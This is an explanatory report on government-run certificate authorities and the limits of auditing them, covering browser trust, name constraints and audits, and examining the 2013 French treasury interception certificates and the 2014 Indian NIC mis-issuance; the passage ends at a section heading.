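# Government-operated certificate authorities and the limits of auditing state signers

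## How government certificate authorities are trusted and audited

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that signs digital certificates to confirm that a cryptographic key belongs to a named website. Web browsers use these signatures to tell a genuine site from an impostor. Most CAs are companies, but ministries and state agencies run some of them. *Government Certification Authorities*, an old working draft by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, lists the governments of France, Spain, the Netherlands, Turkey, Taiwan, Japan and Hong Kong among those whose certificates Firefox then accepted. A government CA has the same technical power as a commercial one, but its owner also makes the law, often has some control over the country's networks, and in some cases approves the auditor.

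### From root certificate to website

Digital signatures depend on a pair of linked keys. The holder signs with a private key and keeps it secret; anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't make one. A website's certificate is a file containing the site's domain name, its public key, the certificate's dates of validity and a certificate authority's (CA's) signature covering all of this information.

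When a user opens, say, a bank's website, the server sends its certificate and usually one or more others, and the browser goes through roughly these steps:

1. It checks that the name in the website certificate matches the address the user asked for, that the certificate is in date, and that the server holds the private key.
2. It checks the signature on the website certificate, using the public key in an intermediate certificate. (An intermediate certificate gives its holder the power to sign further certificates.)
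3. It checks the signature on the intermediate certificate with the key from the certificate one level up, and repeats this until it arrives at a root certificate.
4. It looks for that root certificate in a list that came with the browser or the operating system, the root store.

Cooper's *RFC 5280* sets out the full algorithm, which has many more checks, but trust depends mostly on the last step. A root certificate bears only its own signature, so it proves nothing by itself, and a browser accepts it because the browser's maker chose to put it on the list. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) reserves the list for CAs that "have demonstrated why continued trust in them is justified". The staff and rules behind such decisions make up a root program. Many of the rules come from the *Latest Baseline Requirements* of the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and browser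 makers that amends them by ballot. These requirements bind a CA only when a root program adopts and enforces them.

None of the four steps checks whether the CA has any connection with the site. Suppose a ministry of agriculture holds an intermediate certificate under an accepted root. It can generate a key pair, put a foreign bank's domain name in a certificate and sign it. The chain ends at a root on the list, so the browser accepts it. The bank's real certificate, from another CA, stays valid, and the browser doesn't compare the two. Anyone who holds the false certificate's private key and sits on the network between the user and the bank can pose as the bank, read all the traffic and pass it along. An interception device is a firewall or proxy that automates this by making a new certificate for each site its users visit.

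The holder of an unrestricted intermediate certificate can issue certificates for any website, so every site's security depends on the least careful holder. Such a certificate differs only slightly from an ordinary website's. The CA/Browser Forum's rules treat a certificate as able to issue others if a single true-or-false field, which marks it as a CA's, is set to true.

### Restricting a signer, or catching it afterwards

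A name constraint limits the domain names for which browsers accept a CA's certificates. *X.509 Name Constraints and FreeIPA* (Tweedale, 2019) explains that a constraint written into a CA's certificate can list permitted parts of the name space, which rules out everything else, or excluded parts. The checking software combines the limits from all the CA certificates in the chain, so a limit in the root's certificate also applies to intermediates. Browsers can also impose constraints in their own code. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.6* (2025) describes constraints of this kind, which restrict a CA to particular top-level or second-level domains and may go beyond any limits in the CA's certificates.

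Nobody can change a certificate after it is signed, so including a constraint in it requires the signer's cooperation and, for a root already in use, a new root. A browser maker can impose a constraint through a software update without the CA's agreement, but this protects only that browser's users.

Revoking a certificate means withdrawing it before it expires. The CA publishes a signed list of the certificates it has revoked. Browser makers also distribute their own blocklists, which matter when the CA is slow or is itself at fault. Someone must notice a bad certificate before it can be added to either list.

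With key pinning, a browser carries a built-in list of the keys allowed for a particular site and rejects any other key there, whichever CA has signed for it. Google did this in Chrome for its own domains, and Wilson's *In the Wake of Unauthorized Certificate Issuance by the Indian CA NIC* credits the practice with exposing false Google certificates in 2014. Pinning does not protect the great majority of sites, because they aren't on the list.

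Certificate Transparency is a system of public, append-only logs of issued certificates that anyone can search. Chrome has required proof of logging for new certificates since 2018, so a CA that wants Chrome to accept a false certificate has to leave a public record of it. Logging doesn't prevent a CA from signing a false certificate, and the record is useful only if the domain's owner or someone else checks the logs.

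### What an auditor does

All of these tools restrain or expose a CA from outside, and the audit is the only routine check of its internal operations. A CA publishes a certification practice statement (CPS), which describes how it verifies applicants, guards its keys and issues certificates. At least once a year, an outside auditor tests the CA's conduct against the CPS and one of two standards. The first, WebTrust, comes from the North American accountancy profession, and CPA Canada publishes the list of licensed auditors. The other comes from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, and auditors must be accredited to use it.

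The Forum's rules require audit periods of at most a year with no gaps between them, and give the CA three months after each period ends to publish the report. The report identifies every root and intermediate certificate in scope, the criteria, and the versions of the CPS that the auditor consulted. The root programs receive it as an attestation, a signed letter stating the auditor's opinion. For WebTrust, Mozilla's *CA/Audit Statements* lists the alternatives to a clean opinion: a qualified opinion (clean except for a stated problem), an adverse opinion, or a disclaimer, which means the auditor couldn't form an opinion. Microsoft's *Audit Requirements* describes software that parses the letters for names, dates and certificate fingerprints, and returns the ones that fail. This checks the paperwork but gives Microsoft little information about how the CA behaves.

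Audits cover a past period, which limits what they can catch. A certificate issued on the first day of the audit year may be fifteen months old when the report on that year appears. Under the current schedule, website certificates last at most 200 days, falling to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. A false one can therefore be used and expire before the auditor writes the report that covers it. An intermediate certificate usually lasts for years, so an auditor has a better chance of catching a false one before it expires.

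The other feature is sampling, since no auditor re-verifies every certificate. The Forum sets a figure only for the CA's own self-audits, which must cover, at least quarterly, a random sample of 3% of new certificates (or one certificate, if that is more), but that figure is enough to illustrate the problem. A 3% sample has a 3% chance of including any given bad certificate. With *k* bad certificates in a large batch, the chance of drawing at least one is about 1 − 0.97^*k*, which is 26% for ten and passes one half only at 23. Sampling therefore works well for finding a faulty routine that spoils hundreds of certificates, but poorly for finding a single false one, which may be all an eavesdropper needs. These odds also assume that the CA's records include the bad certificate and that the checker would recognise it.

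An audit also depends on the quality of the CPS, because a CA can easily meet vague commitments. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026), which announced a new edition of its root policy, acknowledges that some CPSs offer only high-level descriptions and that standard audit reports give "only limited visibility" into a CA's controls and how the auditor tested them. For audit periods starting in or after July 2027, CAs that issue website certificates will have to obtain an additional report describing the controls, the testing procedures, the results and any exceptions. Mozilla expects to read these reports mostly when something has prompted a review.

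According to Mozilla's draft on government CAs, a CA's inclusion in the root store means Mozilla has verified that the CA's practices are public, that a qualified independent auditor has examined them, and that, based on public evidence, the CA complies with policy. The draft leaves open whether anyone should take inclusion as a sign that the CA "is not evil".

### The equivalent audit

Governments have often asked root programs to accept an equivalent audit, which is a government's own assessment used in place of a WebTrust or ETSI audit, partly for bureaucratic reasons. Wilson explains that a government CA often has to use an internal assessment scheme that its government mandates for many kinds of official systems, and he gives American and British examples. Australia has such a scheme specifically for certificates, the Australian Government's *Compliance Audit Program* (2015), which follows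 the government's own protective-security framework and information-security manual. An agency that has already gone through one of these assessments may reasonably object to paying an accountancy firm to repeat much of the work.

The CA/Browser Forum still allows a government CA to use a different internal audit scheme if its certificate policy requires one. The scheme must either cover everything in WebTrust or ETSI or have "comparable criteria that are available for public review". The auditor must also be independent of the CA. But a government may well have written the certificate policy that creates the exception, and "comparable" is open to broad interpretation.

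Microsoft also accepts equivalent audits from government CAs, but it then restricts their website certificates to domains that the government controls. The CA selects a third-party auditor, which must show that the CA obeys local law and that the audit substantially meets the WebTrust or ETSI standard. In its letter, the auditor must list the statutes it applied, describe how they match the ordinary criteria, and attest that it is an independent agency authorized by the CA's own government and meets that government's criteria for auditors. A government CA that obtains a WebTrust or ETSI audit instead avoids the domain restriction, and Microsoft treats it as a commercial CA. Several have done so, and by 2015 the government CAs of Hong Kong and Spain had WebTrust audits.

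The auditors' independence is doubtful. One complaint in Mozilla's draft is that some government CAs are audited by other government agencies, "so essentially by themselves". Wilson, writing for the CA Security Council, questioned whether equivalence was still viable after the Indian incident of 2014. The council spoke for commercial CAs, which had an interest in making government rivals bear the same costs, but the point doesn't depend on who makes it. An auditor needs to be able to report bad news, which is harder when it answers to the same minister as the CA.

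The equivalent audit relaxes inspection for government CAs, which matters more because they also have the least money at stake. The Forum's rules require a CA to compensate browser makers for losses from its certificates, "except in the case where the CA is a government entity". They also exempt internal government auditing agencies from the liability insurance that other auditors carry. According to Mozilla's draft, a government CA has no commercial interest, so removal from the root store hurts it less than it would hurt a company.

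### Which authorities count as governmental

Any special rule for government CAs needs a test for which CAs count as government CAs, and none of the proposed tests works well. Mozilla's draft page collects several of these tests. The page is undated and unfinished, and its lists of CAs are historical. They are useful for the debate over what counts as a government CA, but they don't show which CAs Firefox accepts today.

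The obvious test for a government certificate authority (CA) is whether a government owns or operates it, but several CAs in the draft are hard to classify this way. The draft classes the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) as a non-profit operated by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. HARICA belongs to the network of Greek universities, Chunghwa Telecom is a telephone company in Taiwan, and PROCERT is a private firm accredited by the Venezuelan state. Izenpe, in the Basque Country, claimed to be a government CA, but the draft's compilers weren't sure that it was.

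Other ways of defining a government CA are worse. Counting every organisation that supplies certificates to a government agency would probably include every CA in the program, according to the draft. A test based on the share of business that a CA does with its own government would need a threshold, which the draft leaves as "x%". A CA could easily avoid a test based on the word "Government" in its name by dropping the word. Use of the audit exception is on record, but a ministry could leave that category by hiring a WebTrust auditor, without any change in who controls the CA.

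The most interesting candidate test is whether a CA's operator also has authority over domain names. CNNIC runs the registry for .cn, so it controls the records that CAs consult to find out who owns a .cn domain. It could change those records for any .cn site and obtain a certificate from an unsuspecting commercial CA abroad. This power covers only .cn names, and restricting CNNIC's own CA would not protect them, because CNNIC could still get certificates from other CAs.

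Microsoft has defined "government CA" in two ways. Under its 2015 rules, a government CA was an entity that the sovereign government had established and that it controlled, directly or indirectly, "anywhere in the PKI chain". The later version defines it only as an entity that signs the Government Program Agreement. This is much easier to administer, but it no longer depends on whether a government controls the CA. The Forum's glossary defines "Government Entity" but not "Government CA", although the audit exception depends on the second term.

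For most purposes, a CA can be called governmental if a state body owns or operates it, and state-linked if the state controls or part-owns the operator. A state can also obtain signatures from a CA that fits neither label, because a court or security service can order a private CA to sign. According to Mozilla's draft, some CAs had been asked to address this in their certification practice statement (CPS). The recommendation at the time was only that the CA disclose which country's law it is primarily subject to and promise to verify that an order is lawful before carrying it out.

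## France, 2013: a treasury department signs for Google's domains

ANSSI, the French government's information security agency, ran a root certificate that Firefox, Chrome and Microsoft's software accepted. In December 2013 Google discovered unauthorised certificates, issued under this root, for several of its domains. They came from the French treasury rather than from a break-in at the agency. The treasury had loaded an intermediate certificate into an interception device on its own network, and the device was signing certificates for the sites that staff visited.

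### The chain from ANSSI to the device

Mozilla's engineers handled the case in a bug report, Koenig's *Misissued Google certificates from DCSSI* (DCSSI was ANSSI's earlier name). There, Gervase Markham of Mozilla worked out who held each certificate, mostly from the names it contained.

| Certificate | Holder | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| IGC/A, the root | ANSSI | ANSSI |
| MINEFI root authority | Finance ministry | ANSSI |
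| AC Racine DGTPE | Treasury directorate | Finance ministry |
| AC DGTPE Signature Authentification | Treasury directorate | Treasury directorate |
| AC DG Trésor SSL | Treasury | Treasury directorate |
| Name withheld | Interception device | Treasury |
| Certificates for Google's domains | Interception device | Interception device |

Apart from its own root, ANSSI signed only one certificate in this chain, the finance ministry's. The ministry and the treasury created all the certificates below it. The ministry also had a self-signed certificate with the same key, so Markham presumed that the ministry had already been running a private CA and that ANSSI's signature made this CA publicly trusted.

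A chain of this length was within the rules. According to Mozilla's *Add French Government (DCSSI) CA certificate*, a summary of the original application, ANSSI gave each government organisation an intermediate certificate, which it could use to create more for its own divisions. There were at least 20 departmental CAs at the time, and ANSSI expected up to 60. A CA's certificate can cap the number of intermediates below it. When ANSSI applied to add a successor root in 2011, a form gave this cap as zero. ANSSI's representative corrected the form in Mozilla's *Add IGC/A RSA4096 SHA256 root certificate*, saying the value was "of course" unlimited.

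The first irregular link was the treasury's intermediate certificate for SSL, the older name for the encryption that protects web traffic. The treasury directorate had set up the parent certificate for signature and authentication, and someone used it to create a CA for websites. Markham thought this "suspicious and wrong", but it was technically possible. The parent certificate's key-usage field allowed it to sign other certificates, and only its name suggested a narrower purpose.

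The clear breach came when the treasury signed an intermediate certificate for the interception device. ANSSI's policy allowed website certificates only for servers under the exclusive responsibility of French authorities, and Mozilla's policy required a CA to check that an applicant controlled the domain. A device that signs for any site its users visit can't comply with either policy. Mozilla had also warned every CA in February 2012 that it might remove a root if it found an intermediate under that root being used to intercept traffic after 27 April.

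### Discovery and revocation

Google's *Further improving digital certificate security* (2013) dates the discovery to late on 3 December. Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, attributed the discovery to Chrome's key pinning. Google blocked the device's intermediate certificate in Chrome, then alerted ANSSI and the other browser makers. Google first guessed that a CA had broken its own procedures and that no large attack on users was under way, although it found the certificate's appearance outside France odd. Google's Adam Langley later asked Mozilla to hide comments in the bug report that revealed the device's vendor and the location of a French government office. That office may have been abroad, which would explain the sighting, but this is a guess.

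Markham, who happened to be in France, spoke to ANSSI twice on the morning of 5 December. According to the treasury's revocation list, it revoked the SSL intermediate at 10:26 that morning, Paris time, for "cessation of operation", the standard code for a certificate that its holder no longer needs. ANSSI told Mozilla that technicians deleted the certificates and their keys from the equipment that afternoon. Google made the incident public on 7 December, and Mozilla's *Revoking Trust in one ANSSI Certificate* (2013) followed two days later. Mozilla's *Mis-issued ANSSI/DCSSI certificate* (2013) records that Firefox 26 came out on 10 December with its own block.

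The browsers' blocks mattered because the official revocation did almost nothing. Software normally finds a revocation list through an address inside the certificate. Neither the treasury's SSL intermediate nor the device's contained such an address or pointed to an online status service, the usual alternative. The treasury had therefore put the certificate on a list that browsers had no way of finding. Mozilla engineer Brian Smith admitted that Firefox "basically never" checked intermediates for revocation, so the omission made little practical difference in that browser.

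The revocation lists that did exist also suggest poor supervision. Each list gives the date of the next one, and software may rely on its old copy until then. The treasury directorate had issued an empty list on 9 September 2011 and scheduled the next for 13 September 2014. The finance ministry's list, also empty, ran from June 2013 to June 2015, even though the Baseline Requirements by then allowed twelve months at most. ANSSI's own list ran for five weeks and was the only one in the chain that looked properly maintained. Anyone who opened these files could have seen the problem, but apparently nobody responsible for the hierarchy had done so in two years.

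### How much of it was human error

ANSSI blamed "a human error" made during work to strengthen the finance ministry's IT security. In a statement quoted by Softpedia, the agency said the mistake had no consequences for the security of the administration's network or for the public. The agency also told Google that the people on the treasury's network knew about the inspection.

Several specialists found ANSSI's explanation hard to believe. Larry Seltzer, writing on an Electronic Frontier Foundation mailing list, could imagine someone making an intermediate for a test but couldn't see how it came to sign for Google. Kaiser (2013), in *New bad Google MITM cert*, replied that the explanation made no technical sense and looked like a failed PR attempt. He said his guess was that the ministry was spying on its employees. Jan Schejbal, a regular critic in Mozilla's policy forum, asked how anyone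 could "accidentally" create and deploy an interception CA.

The simple answer to Seltzer's puzzle is that, as Markham thought, the device had probably produced the Google certificates in normal operation, so nobody at the treasury had to choose Google as a target. Schejbal's objection is harder to answer, because somebody did have to create the intermediate and load it into the device. Mozilla later dropped the idea of an accident. In *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC*, a 2015 analysis that compares a Chinese case with this one, Mozilla wrote that the treasury had decided to intercept traffic so that it could block websites it considered unsafe, and "issued themselves a further intermediate" to do it.

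The choice of chain could have been a mistake. An employer that wants to inspect its own network can create a private root and install it on its own computers, which leaves everyone else's browser unaffected. The treasury instead used a chain that browsers worldwide trusted. Phillip Hallam-Baker, a contributor to the same forum, suggested that an organisation can have expertise in certificates without everyone in it understanding the constraints. Erwann Abalea, who knew the French hierarchy well, was "pretty sure" that the ministries didn't know the duties of a public CA. This seems the most likely explanation. It makes ANSSI's account more credible but does little to excuse the agency. As Schejbal replied, an agency that knew the duties shouldn't have given intermediate certificates to ministries that didn't.

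The evidence that the harm was limited is decent, but it came largely from ANSSI, which had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Mozilla said only that it believed the interception had stayed within the treasury's internal network. Markham (2013), in *New bad Google MITM cert*, likewise wrote only that, as far as anyone was aware, there had been no attack on the CA and no security breach.

### What the audits covered

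An auditor who examined ANSSI's signing records would have found one certificate for the finance ministry and nothing wrong with it. The misconduct occurred four signatures further down the certificate chain and was recorded in the treasury's records. The value of the audits therefore depends on whether anyone also examined the ministries.

Mozilla had noticed the risk when it first assessed the root. Its application form listed problematic practices, including letting outside organisations run unconstrained intermediates. The entry for France was "Yes", followed by an assurance that government rules required each organisation "to follow the CPS" and to undergo audits. Mozilla then marked the audit section complete and recorded no issues. But the only official decision the form cites concerns the root, and it mentions no audit report on any ministry. ANSSI's rules required ministries to permit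 audits, but that does not show that any had taken place.

A later letter gives more detail. Pailloux (2011), in *Attestation de réalisation d’audits relatifs à l’IGC/A en 2010*, lists the audits of 2010 for Mozilla's chief executive:

- a surveillance audit of the gendarmerie's CA in March
- an initial audit of the foreign ministry's CA in June
- an initial audit of the agriculture ministry's CA in September and October, with the accountancy firm Ernst & Young helping to review the documents as an experiment
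- a surveillance audit of the root in December, which found deviations and led to a plan to correct them

The finance ministry is missing. ANSSI's policy was to audit a ministry's CA before signing for it, so it may have audited the finance ministry's CA in another year. But an initial audit couldn't have covered intermediates that the treasury created afterwards. Neither the application nor the 2011 letter shows that anyone ever audited the treasury's part of the hierarchy.

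Patrick Pailloux, the head of ANSSI, signed the letter. The original application had named the auditor as the SGDN, the prime minister's defence secretariat, which included DCSSI, and had described the audit as a "WebTrust CA Equivalent". When ANSSI applied to add its successor root, Abalea asked whether this counted as a third-party audit, since the auditor and the CA both answered to the prime minister. An ANSSI representative replied that national security required the relevant government organisation to do the audits, and that this organisation was ANSSI (Wilson, 2012, *ANSSI Root Inclusion Request for Renewed Root*). The agency kept auditors and operators in two independent teams. Kathleen Wilson, who handled CA applications for Mozilla, recalled that Mozilla had settled the matter in 2009 on the basis that the auditing organisation was separate from the group running the root.

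In May 2015, Mozilla's *Name-constraining government CAs, or not* (Markham, 2015) still listed ANSSI as one of two included government CAs that other parts of their own governments audited (the other was Turkish). That was generous, given that ANSSI had told Mozilla it audited itself. Outsiders also couldn't check the auditors' work against ANSSI's practice statement, because the agency restricted that document to administrators, auditors and operators.

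The audits also missed problems that outsiders could see. ANSSI's statement on its 2011 audit claimed conformity with the Baseline Requirements, but ANSSI lacked the online revocation service they required. Abalea pointed this out more than a year before the incident, and Kathleen Wilson agreed that it was "concerning" to see compliance claimed without mention of the exception. Wilson had struggled to get a statement at all. In 2011, in *Need updated audit for IGC/A root certificate*, she had threatened to recommend removing the root after ANSSI failed to answer her messages. After the treasury incident, a commenter on Steinberg's *Remove ANSSI / IGC/A Root Certificate* noted that the latest audit on file dated from the end of 2011, and that ANSSI should have provided one for 2012 by March 2013.

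Volunteers and competitors did better within days, using only public data. On 10 December Rob Stradling of Comodo, a commercial CA, used an early Certificate Transparency log to compile and post a list of the website names in every certificate he could find under the French root. Other participants in Wilson's forum thread *Revoking Trust in one ANSSI Certificate* (2013) went through it. The education ministry had signed two certificates for "your.server.address.com", evidently the placeholder text from a form, and others for names with the last letters cut off. More than 100 entries were private network addresses, although ANSSI had told Mozilla that it didn't issue certificates for these. Abalea looked at 14 CAs directly under the root. Four of their certificates had no revocation address, one pointed to a list nearly a year out of date, and the one for the gendarmerie's CA, which ANSSI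 had audited in 2010, pointed to a server name that didn't resolve.

These findings show how little the root's operator knew, or did, about the CAs beneath it, though none of them involved interception. Each ministry could create intermediates, and the divisions that received them could create more. ANSSI had no record of its own that it could use to count them. Abalea knew of at least 12 public bodies with CAs directly under the root, "and who knows how many" lower down. In January 2013, Mozilla asked CAs to search their databases for intermediates that nobody should trust. In France, that could only work if every ministry and division searched its own records.

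Mozilla was already phasing in a remedy. Version 2.1 of its policy, published in February 2013, required a CA either to constrain each intermediate technically or to disclose it and have it audited. The rule took full effect in May 2014, but ANSSI had told Mozilla that it didn't expect to comply fully before December 2015 or January 2016. *Distrust PM/SGDN's Root Certificate and Remove It Until the CA is Compliant*, by a user called david, asked Mozilla not to wait that long. Kathleen Wilson answered that governments need time to budget the money. That is a reasonable excuse for late paperwork, but Eddy Nigg of StartCom, another commercial CA, pointed out that CAs had been required for years to check who controls a domain, and that this had nothing to do with budgets.

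### Why Mozilla blocked the treasury's intermediate

Google's first block covered only the device's intermediate certificate, as did Kai Engert's first patch for Mozilla. Camilo Viecco, a Mozilla engineer, proposed blocking the treasury's SSL intermediate instead, partly because its owners "should be the ones feeling the pain". Smith objected that the bug wasn't about punishing anybody. Engert's patch dealt with the known problem and would disrupt the fewest users, and Mozilla could widen the block once it knew more.

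Markham changed Smith's mind by pointing out that whoever controlled the treasury's intermediate could replace the device's certificate as soon as browsers blocked it, and that Mozilla didn't know how many other devices already had one. Blocking the intermediate would also probably affect few people outside the French government, because the treasury's public website used a certificate from a different CA. Smith prepared a new patch. Meanwhile, ANSSI told the browser makers that it had revoked the intermediate, and Google moved Chrome's block up to that certificate.

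The same reasoning could justify going higher in the certificate chain, since the treasury directorate could have replaced its SSL intermediate just as easily. But each step up would disrupt more legitimate sites. Certificates under the finance ministry's CA protected, among other things, the site where people paid their taxes.

### The restriction to French domains

Blocking one intermediate left the others under the root able to sign for any site. Schejbal and others wanted Mozilla to remove the root. On 10 December Kathleen Wilson proposed keeping it but limiting it to names under .gouv.fr, the French government's own domain, and perhaps a few education domains. Smith supported her, arguing that any further mis-issuance could then harm only French government websites, while services such as tax collection would continue to work. He also doubted that other browser makers would copy a full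 removal, but expected them to accept a restriction.

The education domains immediately caused problems. France's schools are administered by regional academies with their own domain names, and one participant listed 35 of these names, some under the domains of overseas territories such as New Caledonia. Schejbal warned that Mozilla would end up doing a CA's work if it had to decide which names belonged on the list.

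Google chose a broader and simpler limit on 12 December. Chrome would accept the root's certificates only under .fr and the domains of 12 overseas territories, such as .gp for Guadeloupe and .tf for the French Southern and Antarctic Lands. Mozilla adopted the same 13 domains and wrote the limit into NSS, the library that Firefox uses to check certificates.

This name constraint covered the unseen intermediates without anyone having to find them. It applied to every chain that ended at the French root, however long, and didn't depend on the ministries' cooperation. If it had been in force earlier, Chrome and Firefox would have rejected a certificate for google.com from the treasury's device even without key pinning or a block.

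But Smith's argument for .gouv.fr doesn't apply to .fr, which is open to businesses and private individuals. A careless or malicious treasury could have issued a certificate for google.fr or a French bank, and browsers without a pin for that site would have accepted it. The constraint therefore protected people using sites outside France's domains much more than users of ordinary French sites, many of whom live where the French state can most easily intercept their connections.

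### The end of the root

ANSSI never got its successor root into Firefox. Mozilla intended to apply the same constraint to it and still wanted, among other things, an audit against the Baseline Requirements. ANSSI eventually withdrew its request because of the complexity and cost.

The old root stayed in Firefox until version 51. In 2016 ANSSI told Mozilla that it would finish moving to new certificates by 31 December, and Mozilla planned to remove the root after that date. Mozilla then learned that CAs in the French hierarchy were still issuing website certificates with SHA-1, an obsolete algorithm that makes signatures easier to forge. In *Remove IGC/A root certificate*, Wilson brought the removal forward but decided against an emergency security update because the constraint was already in place.

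## India, 2014: the regulator, the authority and the auditor's approval in one ministry

In France, the agency that ran the root also audited the ministries beneath it. India had a more formal system, with a statute, a regulator and private auditors, but the regulator and one of the CAs it licensed belonged to the same ministry. In the summer of 2014 someone used that CA to issue certificates for Google's and Yahoo's domains. The Indian authorities have never given a convincing public account of how many certificates there were.

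### A licence in the form of a signature

India's Information Technology Act of 2000 created the Controller of Certifying Authorities (CCA). An electronic signature is valid in an Indian court only if it uses a certificate from a CA that the CCA has licensed. The CCA also runs the national root. When it licenses a CA, it signs that CA's certificate, so any software that accepts the root also accepts certificates from the new CA. The CCA doesn't issue certificates to websites or individuals itself.

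In 2010 the CCA had seven CAs under its root. One served the banks, another belonged to the telephone company MTNL, and others to firms such as Tata Consultancy Services and eMudhra. The National Informatics Centre (NIC), which runs the central government's websites and its senior officials' email, had held a licence since 2003. By 2014 the NIC had three intermediate certificates, each signed under a different generation of the CCA's root.

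Both the CCA and NIC were part of the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, as Ben Wilson pointed out in his article for the CA Security Council. In Mozilla's *Add NIC (India) Root CA Certificate*, the record of NIC's application to Firefox's root store, NIC's representative argued that NIC wasn't really an intermediate CA, because the CCA was a licensing body and its signature was a licence. That may be correct in Indian law, but a browser still treats NIC's certificate as an intermediate with no limit on the sites it can sign for.

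### From discovery to suspension

The earliest known unauthorised certificate dates from 25 June 2014. NewsClick's *Government Digital Security Infrastructure Hacked*, an Indian news report from that July which relies heavily on an unnamed official, dates three more to 30 June. Google learned of false certificates for its domains on 2 July, blocked them in Chrome, and alerted NIC, the CCA and Microsoft. On 3 July the CCA told Google that it had revoked all of NIC's intermediates, and Google blocked those too.

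The CCA's speed counts in its favour. Within about a day of a foreign company's complaint, the regulator had cut off a sister organisation that served the whole central government.

Google described the three certificates as revoked, but the CCA's website notice, quoted in SiliconIndia's *Looking Into Unauthorized Digital Certificates Issue*, called them suspended, and the minister later also said "suspended" in parliament. A CA can lift a suspension, while a revocation is meant to be permanent. The government seems to have lifted this suspension within weeks but barred NIC from issuing certificates for at least six months. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from a garbled copy of a *Hindustan Times* story on a blog, Digital Signature News (2014). The story did exist, since *Security breach in NIC, critical data at risk* (Dissent, 2014) reproduced its opening paragraphs at the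 time.

The browser makers' blocks didn't depend on the CCA's decision. A reader commenting on Google's announcement complained that Chrome and Internet Explorer still rejected NIC's certificates after the CCA had reinstated NIC. Microsoft had put the three intermediates on the Windows list of untrusted certificates. Newer versions of Windows fetched the list automatically, but Windows Server 2003 needed a separate update, which Microsoft didn't release until 17 July.

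### How many certificates

On 8 July the CCA told Google its investigation had found that someone had compromised NIC's issuance process and that there were four bad certificates, three for Google domains and one for Yahoo's. Google had known about only one of those three. It also knew of others that weren't on the CCA's list, and concluded that "the scope of the breach is unknown". Each side had found certificates the other had missed, so there could easily have been more that neither had found.

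In an advisory published on 10 July, Microsoft (2014) listed 45 domain names that an attacker could impersonate. Ben Wilson counted 18 that belonged to Google and 27 that belonged to Yahoo. (One of the 18, www.static.com, looks like a mistake for Google's www.gstatic.com.) The list is consistent with the CCA's figure, because a single certificate can contain dozens of names, and four or five certificates could have covered all 45.

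The names on the certificates are more informative. They include those of Yahoo's login pages and the servers from which mail programs collect Gmail messages, which an attacker would choose in order to steal passwords or read email. Chrome's key pinning would not have protected someone using a separate mail program on Windows. But Microsoft knew of no attacks, and Google had no indication of widespread abuse.

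It is also unclear what the intruder obtained. Microsoft's advisory gives the cause in one place as an intermediate certificate that NIC had improperly issued, but elsewhere describes misuse of NIC's CA to sign website certificates. An intruder who has an intermediate certificate and its private key can sign any number of certificates outside NIC's system, and NIC will have no record of them, whereas one who can only submit requests to that system has to return for each new certificate and may leave a record each time. Wilson couldn't tell from the advisory whether the intruder had obtained an intermediate certificate and its key.

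Even in the milder case, the CCA's count depended on the accuracy of NIC's logs. According to Digital Signature News, Matt Thomlinson of Microsoft warned Indian officials in a letter of 25 July that the attacker could have altered the logs and erased evidence of other certificates. NewsClick's source similarly described code that skipped the system's checks and left no trace of who had used it. Chrome didn't yet require Certificate Transparency, so outsiders had no complete public record to compare with NIC's logs.

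### What the auditors had to examine

Wilson's article is the fullest critique of how India supervised NIC, and it comes from NIC's commercial rivals. DigiCert, a commercial CA, took the same position in *Indian CA Issues Rogue Certificates* (Woodfield, 2014), which argued that regional CAs should face the same audits as global ones. But Wilson's main facts come from Indian documents, and NIC's statements to Mozilla support several of them.

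The written audit requirements were substantial. The rules under the Information Technology Act required an audit of nine subjects, including physical security, the CA's technology, its compliance with its CPS, and the regulations the CCA prescribed. They also required checks of security policy, physical security and operational planning at least twice a year. NIC told Mozilla that an external auditor accredited by the CCA examined it every year and that it had an internal audit every six months. The external auditors also sampled the offices that vetted applicants and had to visit every new one.

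CyberQ Consulting, a private firm, was the external auditor whose statements reached Mozilla. It examined NIC from 5 to 22 February 2010 and then signed what NIC called an "Audit Equivalency Certificate", which stated that the audit had met the CCA's guidelines and that those guidelines were equivalent to WebTrust 1.0. NIC had been making the same claim before CyberQ's first statement arrived. Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson emailed CyberQ to confirm that the document was genuine. This was Mozilla's normal procedure, but it only protected against forgery. The audit report was not public, and Ben Wilson of the CA Security Council wrote that without more detail the council couldn't agree that the two standards were equivalent.

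CyberQ's 2010 audit is very little evidence of the state of NIC's systems in June 2014. It took place more than four years before the false certificates were issued. If NIC followed the rules, it had several more audits in between, but nobody cited their results in the public argument. The 2010 audit also came before the CA/Browser Forum's network security requirements of January 2013, which cover access controls, system configuration, logging, monitoring and patching. Wilson thought these requirements addressed many of the likely causes of the incident, though he acknowledged that he was writing before the facts were known.

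The CCA's guidelines for website certificates were more recent, dated April 2013, but only two pages long. In Mozilla's *Add CCA India root certificate*, the record of the regulator's own application, Kathleen Wilson asked when licensees had to comply with them, how anyone would verify that they did, and what the CCA intended to do about the Baseline Requirements. The record contains no reply before its next entry, a report of the 2014 incident.

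NIC's CPS was no better on the most important point, how NIC established that an applicant controlled a domain. It committed NIC only to querying the appropriate domain registry. When Kathleen Wilson asked what NIC did with the answer, NIC said an audited document explained this and summarised the procedure as a paper form, a domain lookup, and a phone call, email or interview in case of doubt. Wilson asked for a link to the document and apparently never received one. NIC published an addendum to its CPS in January 2013, but later that year she was still listing points that needed clarification.

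Vague rules about domains probably didn't cause the incident, because an intruder who controls the issuing software can skip the domain check, however well the CPS describes it. Weak network security is a more plausible cause. NewsClick's source, an official, described a more basic failure. The official said a fire at NIC's Delhi headquarters had put the main system out of action about a month earlier, and NIC was issuing certificates from its back-up site in Hyderabad. The official also said the CCA was supposed to audit the back-up system completely before NIC moved to it, but hadn't.

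Nobody has confirmed this account. NewsClick couldn't reach the CCA or the head of NIC, and its article wrongly describes Google's later restriction on the root as a limit on Google's own services, which casts doubt on the technical details. But if the official was right, no auditor had looked at the system that the intruder broke into, so the quality of CyberQ's audit hardly matters and the fault would lie with the regulator.

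### One ministry

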